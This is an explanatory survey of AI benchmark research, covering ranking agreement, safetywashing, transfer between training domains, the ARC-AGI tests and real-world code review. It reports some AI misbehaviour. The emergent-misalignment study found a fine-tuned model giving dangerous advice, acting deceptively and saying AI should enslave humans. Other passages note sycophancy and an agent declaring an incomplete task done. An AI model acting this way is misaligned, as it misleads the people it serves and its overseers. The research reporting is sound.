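The study compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 before tuning and 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered an average of 24% of model pairs differently before tuning and 12% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only modestly before tuning, with a τ of 0.55, but this rose to 0.84 after. The first component's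 share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuned scores measure a model's *potential*, and that one factor dominates it. This factor rises with the computation used in the original training. For models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning was a good guide to their rankings afterwards, with a τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed an order that already existed.

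For someone choosing a model to train further, this is good evidence that a ranking on one task will carry over to others, as rankings of image classifiers often do. The evidence is weaker for someone who will use a model without further training, because rankings of the models in that state agreed much less. The results also do not show that tuning a model for medicine would improve its mathematics, because each model was trained separately for each test.

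The choice of models and tests probably helped the rankings agree. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large differences in size make a ranking easier to preserve. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The team also left out six benchmarks, for reasons such as fine-tuning failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The team did not include the leading commercial models, and some companies do not easily allow customers to fine-tune theirs.

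### Safety tests that track capability

If most scores rise with general capability, a benchmark named for a more specific property may add little information. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety. They used the first principal component of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score. For image models, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy.

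| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Robustness to difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Robustness to questions written to fool models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
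| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's mistaken answer | −0.67 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The negative figure for sycophancy means that the more capable models in this group were more likely to repeat a user's mistake.

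Correlations can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

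A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever the cause. But evidence that a new safety method works has to show an improvement beyond what greater capability would bring, just as effective robustness counts only accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary score predicts. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

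These correlations can depend on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety among its original 21 models and 0.07 among 19 added later. The samples are small, and the change from the original group to the full set of 40 could be due to chance. The differences between individual models are clearer. Three models with similar capability, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 on safety.

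## Does training in one domain improve performance in others?

Researchers can test for transfer directly by training a copy of a model further in one domain, then comparing it with the original on tasks from other domains. If the copy answers more medical questions correctly after further training only on mathematics, the mathematics training is the likely cause. Correlations between benchmark scores cannot establish that training in one domain caused an improvement in another.

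Let M₀ be the original model, M_A the copy trained in domain A, and s_B the score on tests from domain B. The transferred gain is

s_B(M_A) − s_B(M₀)

Both scores must come from the same starting model, or a difference that existed before the training could explain the gap. Researchers who compare two training methods should give each the same amount of computing and repeat the training several times, because chance affects every run. They should also include tests that are very different from the training tasks. Training may also teach a model to present its answers in the form that graders expect, which can raise scores in many domains without improving any ability.

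*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce worked answers, word by word. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer i a reward r_i, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Training then weights each answer by

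(r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so this method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

### New rules for a familiar task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on altered versions of the training tasks. The tasks were combining the numbers on four playing cards to make 24 and following directions through city streets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images, on each task, then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for both.

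| What changed after training | Before (%) | After more fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| The same, with pictures of the cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions such as "left" replace "north" | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| The same, with pictures of the streets | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards replace black ones | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
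| Cities around the world replace New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

(For the changed directions, the figures are the share of correct steps. The others are the share of completed tasks.)

Further fine-tuning made the model worse on every altered version, while reinforcement learning made it better. The difference was large but depended on the setup. During reinforcement learning, a checking program commented on each answer and the model could try again. On the new card rule, performance improved by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not reward. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much fine-tuning.

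All of these tests use the same two tasks with new rules or new pictures. They are evidence of robustness, but they don't show whether practice with cards would help with anything else.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with the models they came from. Gains in mathematics transferred to other tasks more consistently in the models trained with reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuned ones, but the models also differed in size, data and design.

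To isolate the effect of the training method, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on correct solutions written by a larger model and trained the other with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. The table gives accuracy (%) on ten of their twelve tests.

| Test | Subject | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
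|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
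| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | Recognising made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at AIME problems, but reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, while fine-tuning lowered six of the ten. An average could easily hide this difference. Across science, programming, planning and medicine, fine-tuning raised the mean by 15 points, but nearly all of that came from the planning test. Without that test, the gain is 0.9 points for fine-tuning and 9.5 for reinforcement learning.

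Huan and colleagues attributed the damage to patterns that the fine-tuned model had copied. When they asked it to write a resignation email, it filled its reasoning with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as it might when solving a hard equation. Its wording differed from the original model's most likely choices at 158 points, compared with 14 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

However, the fine-tuned copy learned from another model's writing and the other copy learned from its own, so the experiment changed the source of the text as well as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training data for an explanation and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap.

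The size of the gains is also harder to interpret because the starting model had been trained to continue text but had little training in answering questions in a set format. This may explain scores as low as 10.0% on CoQA. Some of the improvement outside mathematics could come from learning to give a clear final answer.

### Why another team found less transfer

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 18 existing models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points in other domains. Individual results in those other domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, so the average is a poor guide to how any one model performs.

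In their own experiment, they then trained three copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects that rely more on knowledge. None of the copies improved significantly overall outside its own domain. Mathematics training helped with programming, but the mathematics and programming copies both did worse on a group of tests that included medicine, law and finance. Oddly, the copy trained on knowledge-based questions improved at mathematics but got worse at its own kind of question.

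Hu and colleagues conclude that weak transfer is inherent in this kind of training, because the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain was similar with other settings and another base model. But the base model affected whether performance outside the training domain rose or fell. After mathematics training, the small model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. The gap was about five points for each model.

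The small model had already learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had less to gain from general reasoning practice than Huan and colleagues' model, which had only been pretrained. The choice of tests also contributes to the disagreement. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning in mathematics added 2.6 points on the one medical test, far less than it added in programming or science.

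### Six kinds of reasoning

A broader experiment helps show which subjects benefit from training in others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their dataset, Guru, covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program would do without running it) and questions about tables.

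Researchers drew 3,000 problems from each of six domains and trained a separate copy of the same model on each set, plus one copy on all 18,000. The results showed similar patterns for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Mathematics, programming and science scores rose readily after training in other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved substantially only when the training included problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so further training in almost any domain could draw out existing abilities, while the less familiar domains required new skills.

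This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the team did not vary the models' pretraining data. The models were also all from the Qwen family, so the easy transfer into mathematics may be partly specific to Qwen. Earlier researchers had improved Qwen models' mathematics scores even with random or deliberately wrong rewards, which worked much less well on other model families.

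Training in other domains helped with easier mathematics and programming tests but did much less for the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. The model trained on the hard set scored higher on AIME (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%), so choosing the training data by AIME score would have meant worse performance on simple programming.

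The copy trained on all six domains generally matched or beat the specialists in their own domains. It was trained on six times as many problems in total, though no more from each domain. This is good evidence that the domains did not interfere with one another much, but weak evidence of transfer to domains outside the six.

The final Guru models were trained on the whole dataset. Across 17 tests, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.3%, 7.9 points above the best rival trained on public data. Much of its lead came from tasks like those in its training, such as a logic puzzle on which it scored 39.4% and no rival of its size exceeded 1%. On the two tests outside the six training domains, a rival, General Reasoner, beat it by 3.8 points on IFEval and 1.2 on LiveBench. But the larger Guru model led on both.

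The 2025 experiments suggest that the starting model affects transfer at least as much as the training method does. In both direct comparisons, reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than fine-tuning did. Whether it improved them depended on what the model could already do and how close the tests were to the training problems.

### Gains near and far from the training tasks

Three studies from 2026 measured gains both on new items of the training kind and on outside benchmarks.

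In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long office tasks. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 steps with tools such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers. The model rarely succeeded at first, so they fine-tuned it on another model's successful attempts before starting reinforcement learning. They tested it on 40 held-out tasks of the same kind and on five outside benchmarks.

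Alam (2026), in *Trace*, ran a similar test with images. TRACE is a program that generates pictures and questions for 1,000 visual tasks, such as reading charts, solving geometry problems and counting objects. Alam trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 of these questions, then tested them on 24 existing visual benchmarks.

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the test setup instead of the model. Their system, Arbor, uses AI agents to propose, test and combine improvements to software. Arbor used BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that require browsing, to improve a web-search program. The team then tested the program, without further changes, on Humanity's Last Exam and on DeepSearchQA, another set of search questions.

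The last column of the table shows how much the odds of a correct answer increased, which makes gains from different starting points easier to compare.

| Study | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | New office tasks of the training kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 3.4 |
| | Toolathlon (work with many software tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
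| | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| | BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Alam, smaller model | New questions from the training tasks | 24.5 | 41.1 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| | Average of 24 outside benchmarks | 39.3 | 42.9 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
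| Alam, larger model | New questions from the training tasks | 34.3 | 51.6 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| | Average of 24 outside benchmarks | 47.9 | 52.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | New BrowseComp questions | 45.3 | 67.7 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.5 | 31.5 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| | DeepSearchQA | 61.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

Every score or average on tasks outside the training set rose, but by far less than the score on the training tasks. For the visual models, the gain on outside tasks was less than a quarter of the gain on new questions from the training tasks. A developer who reports only a private test drawn from the training tasks could therefore greatly overstate a model's general improvement.

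The office-task result is the most interesting for claims of broad transfer, because the training included no software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. On a library task of the kind used in training, the original model made a partial list of 44 books, read its own list back and declared the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the records before it went on. Such habits could plausibly help in both office work and programming.

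But these percentages come from small numbers of tasks. The 17.5-point gain on new office tasks means 11 successes out of 40 instead of 4. Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so 2.8 points is two or three tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained the model once and reported no error bars, so another run could have produced a noticeably different pattern. The reward also gave partial credit for using tools and finishing normally, which may have taught the model to attempt more tasks. Toolathlon, the outside test with the largest gain, was also the closest to the training. It shared some tools with the training, and its scores had influenced the choice of starting model.

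Alam's result is based on many more questions. The larger model improved on all 24 outside benchmarks and the smaller one on 21. Gains were largest in visual mathematics, at 5.6 points for the larger model and 7.4 for the smaller. In perception and counting, they were 2.8 and 1.5 points. Again, there was only one training run for each model size. The three repeats that Alam reports differ only in the random sampling used to generate a trained model's answers.

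The variety of training tasks may have helped. On the same 24 benchmarks, an existing model trained on computer-generated games averaged 48.0%, barely above the starting model's 47.9%. Another, trained on 25 families of generated visual puzzles, averaged 49.3%, and the TRACE model averaged 52.0%. These models also differed in training methods and compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

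Arbor's search program probably improved because its final design ran several independent searches and chose the answer whose evidence covered most parts of the question. This approach is useful well beyond BrowseComp, but it takes more computing than a single search, which may account for some of the gain. The DeepSearchQA scores varied by more than six points either way, so the eight-point rise is uncertain. Jin and colleagues also used BrowseComp test scores to decide which changes to keep, which makes the 22.3-point gain slightly too favourable. They did not use the other two benchmarks to make those decisions.

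### How well controlled are transfer claims?

Robot researchers depend on transfer even more than language researchers, because real robots are slow and expensive to train. They reuse simulations, data from other robots, videos of people and models trained on web data. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (November 2026), He and Xu reviewed this work and graded the evidence for one transfer claim from each of 185 papers.

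| Grade | What the paper reports | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The robot does the task, with no comparison | 1 |
| E1 | A comparison with results from elsewhere, or with a system that differs in hardware, testing or training budget | 3 |
| E2 | The researchers' own comparison, in which other things changed too | 36 |
| E3 | A comparison in which only the transferred data, model or method differs, with equal training on the target task and the same tests | 130 |
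| E4 | The same as E3, plus the number of repeats and how much the results varied | 15 |

Researchers supported 145 claims (78.4%) with a comparison that isolated what they had transferred, but they also reported the variation across repeated experiments for only 15 (8.1%). Some of the others may have repeated their experiments without publishing the variation. He and Xu found no claim whose specific comparison an independent group had repeated.

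The first figure is encouraging, but it should not be generalised to robot research as a whole, because it covers a selected set of papers and one person did most of the grading. The grades also do not measure an effect's size or practical value, so an E3 experiment with a physical robot can be more useful than an E4 experiment in simulation.

A study can qualify for the top grade, E4, even if it lacks a control. Read literally, the E4 criteria would include Alam's visual study, because it reports the variation over three rounds of answering. But a buyer who wants to know whether the same training would work again needs the variation over several training runs.

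He and Xu also recommend checking whether a robot has kept its earlier abilities. Some robot models start from a network trained on web images and text because it can already recognise many objects and interpret instructions. Further training on robot movements can erode these abilities, so a robot may get better at handling objects but worse at interpreting instructions.

### Unwanted transfer

Training in one domain can also cause unintended behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then gave dangerous advice, acted deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o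 never did.

The team also trained a copy of the model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user said the code was for a computer security class. That copy did not show the broad change in behaviour, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

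## Can a benchmark test generalisation itself?

A developer can get a high score on a game by training a model on millions of rounds of it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that such a score reveals little about intelligence, because unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at a task while hiding how well the system would cope with something new.

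Chollet instead defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how little knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at new tasks. Without the weights that he gave to different tasks, the formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows about a task beforehand, and experience is what it takes in while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the practice examples show. If two systems reach the same skill on a task but one needs ten times as much prior knowledge and practice, that system gets a tenth of the credit.

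Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that would solve a task, and no general method can find that length. A practical test has to limit priors and experience instead. Chollet's attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles.

### From puzzles to games

In this invented ARC-style puzzle, each number stands for a colour, and 0 is black.

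| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 4 0 0 4 0 | 0 4 4 4 4 0 |
| Second example | 7 0 7 0 0 0 | 7 7 7 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 2 0 0 2 | ? |

The answer is 0 0 2 2 2 2, because the rule is to fill the gap between two cells of the same colour. A solver that always coloured the middle four cells would get the first example right and the second wrong. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and require only basic ideas, such as what an object is. Each has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one puzzle doesn't help with another.

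The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests and has released two successors. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three.

| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Before-and-after grids | The same | Turn-based games on a grid |
| What the solver must work out | A rule, from a few examples | Several rules applied together or in sequence | The controls, the rules and the goal |
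| Human solving time | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions or stated goal. They can press a few keys or click on a cell and see what happens. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one. To check that the games differed, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could win both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

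The score depends on how many actions a player needs relative to a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Reasoning between actions does not count as an action. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, but this does not mean that each person solves all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

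### How the private test sets work

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and keeps the rest in two hidden sets. According to its testing policy, it uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models. It has to send these puzzles to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some may leak over time. Very few people can access the *private* set. ARC Prize uses it for its annual competition, where entries run without an internet connection.

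ARC Prize also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models can train on the public puzzles, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. The comparison stops being informative once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

A hidden set prevents a model from memorising answers, but it does not stop a developer from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct reasoning, repeating this millions of times. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, a model trained this way has little left to work out during the test.

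### The record so far

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
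| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to the provider | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, which also reports that o3 reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. For ARC-AGI-2, o3's 3% comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize. The 95.8% is also ARC Prize's figure, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The latest ARC-AGI-3 scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Mowshowitz had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% in November.

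Specialised systems improved too. The winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2's private set scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, Faisal reports.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 that are almost 30 points apart. Both come from the same model, but the test setups (the software through which it plays) differ in what they let it remember.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used *compaction*, which summarises a long history. The score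 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests. It now reports results from two setups. The standard one is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). With the adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%.

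According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less even, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. With the adapter, models also play under conditions closer to those of human players, who could remember their plans from one move to the next.

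A claim that "the model" scores 100% is therefore incomplete. GPT-6.2 Astra can win these games when it keeps its reasoning, and this result is the relevant one for customers whose software also keeps it. The model is much less reliable when it has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also succeed under the standard setup.

The setup also affects how models compare. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with its adapter, according to Faisal. It trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20.5 points on the first score and 2.5 on the second. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but we can't infer from that how it would compare if every model used its own company's memory features.

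### Adaptation or a familiar format?

The scores could mean that models now adapt to unfamiliar tasks, or that developers have trained them on so many ARC-like tasks that the format has become familiar.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training on similar puzzles has inflated scores on its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that Gemini 3 had learned about ARC, but the colour code is public, so the model could have learned it without being trained on millions of puzzles.

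Stronger evidence comes from the 2026 competition, where a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose commercial model, had scored 37.6% a year earlier. The conditions differed, but the small model can do very little of what Opus can, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 evidently does not require general ability. This supports a criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

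The case for adaptation is stronger for ARC-AGI-3. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even after the models learned to win. The model's notes also show it working out each game, using a shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next steps of its plan. Memorised solutions to the public games would not have been enough to win hidden games with different rules.

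But counting actions covers only part of Chollet's formula. It measures experience within the game and leaves out what the model learned beforehand, which could include training on thousands of similar games. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) gives an example of how much prior knowledge can help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after it learned from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. By Chollet's definition, it deserves much less credit than a model that earned the same score without a manual.

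The best models can most likely work out new rules in short, predictable games of this kind, but it is uncertain how far the ability extends beyond them. Marcus (2026), a critic of claims that AGI has arrived, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but its robustness "THE key question". ARC Prize itself notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

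Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two explanations:

- **Old models with better memory.** ARC Prize opened a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in mid-2025, so only models finished before then could not have trained on its published games. If they do well with a provider adapter, practice with the format was not essential.
- **A new format.** ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. A model that adapts well should do reasonably well on it without further training.
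- **Variations on solved puzzles.** *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones. In the invented puzzle above, a model that understands the rule should also be able to fill a vertical gap.
- **Controlled training.** A developer could train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like tasks and one without, much as researchers removed drawings from CLIP's training data.
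- **Secret formats.** For Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, the research group does not reveal which game it uses, so developers cannot easily train for it.

A low score on a new format would not be enough to show that a model fails to generalise. o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but the second test was harder for people too. The version of o3 that scored 75.7% had been trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and OpenAI later released a different version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also says that ARC Prize aims for tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low first scores are partly a result of the design.

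### Learning a board game by practice

EBR-bench, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, measures learning more directly. A model repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game, and can take notes between games. Only its last few games count. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and one game takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at first stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few different decks of cards. An experienced player's guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to their scores, although a more detailed version later helped more.

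A high score alone does not show learning, since a model may simply play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore began to compare long runs with short ones:

learning score = best of the last two games in a ten-game run − best of two games without practice

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players avoid much of the game, although the best human player had used it too. Changing the rules after a model wins is awkward for a benchmark, but Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to the performance of several other leading models.

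Learning scores were zero or negative in July, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models two to three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

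The comparison with people is rough because it is based on 13 players, and Epoch AI calculated their learning scores differently from the models', by subtracting the best of their first two games. Those games did not count, so some players may have tried less hard in them and appeared to learn more than they did. If so, the models are even closer to people than they appear.

Why the models improved is less clear. Epoch AI has seen more capable models write better notes, which fits with learning during play. But EBR-bench has been public since July, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that training on this or similar games would raise scores. Such training could teach a model to play better from its first game, and the learning score would mostly subtract that gain. It could also teach a model to take more useful notes on games of this type, and the learning score would still include that gain.

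## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

The card game Earthborne Rangers has written rules and a final score, but most paid work has neither. Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to "sort out the supplier invoices". The manager may not have decided what counts as sorted. Some invoices are duplicates, and an old email corrects another. The manager will probably ask for something slightly different after seeing a first attempt. No program can mark the final result right or wrong.

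Benchmarks usually leave these difficulties out, since a fair comparison needs the same task and the same scoring for every model. A model's test scores may therefore improve much more, or much less, than its performance on the job. Researchers have compared the two most thoroughly in software.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes hidden tests. The maintainers who decide what goes into a project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 (METR, 2026). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

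The reviewers also assessed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. Some rejections therefore reflect personal taste, or the difficulty of judging an old fault without the usual automatic checks. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval has an adjusted score of 50%.

After the adjustment, the approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score on average (standard error 2.7). Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the fault.

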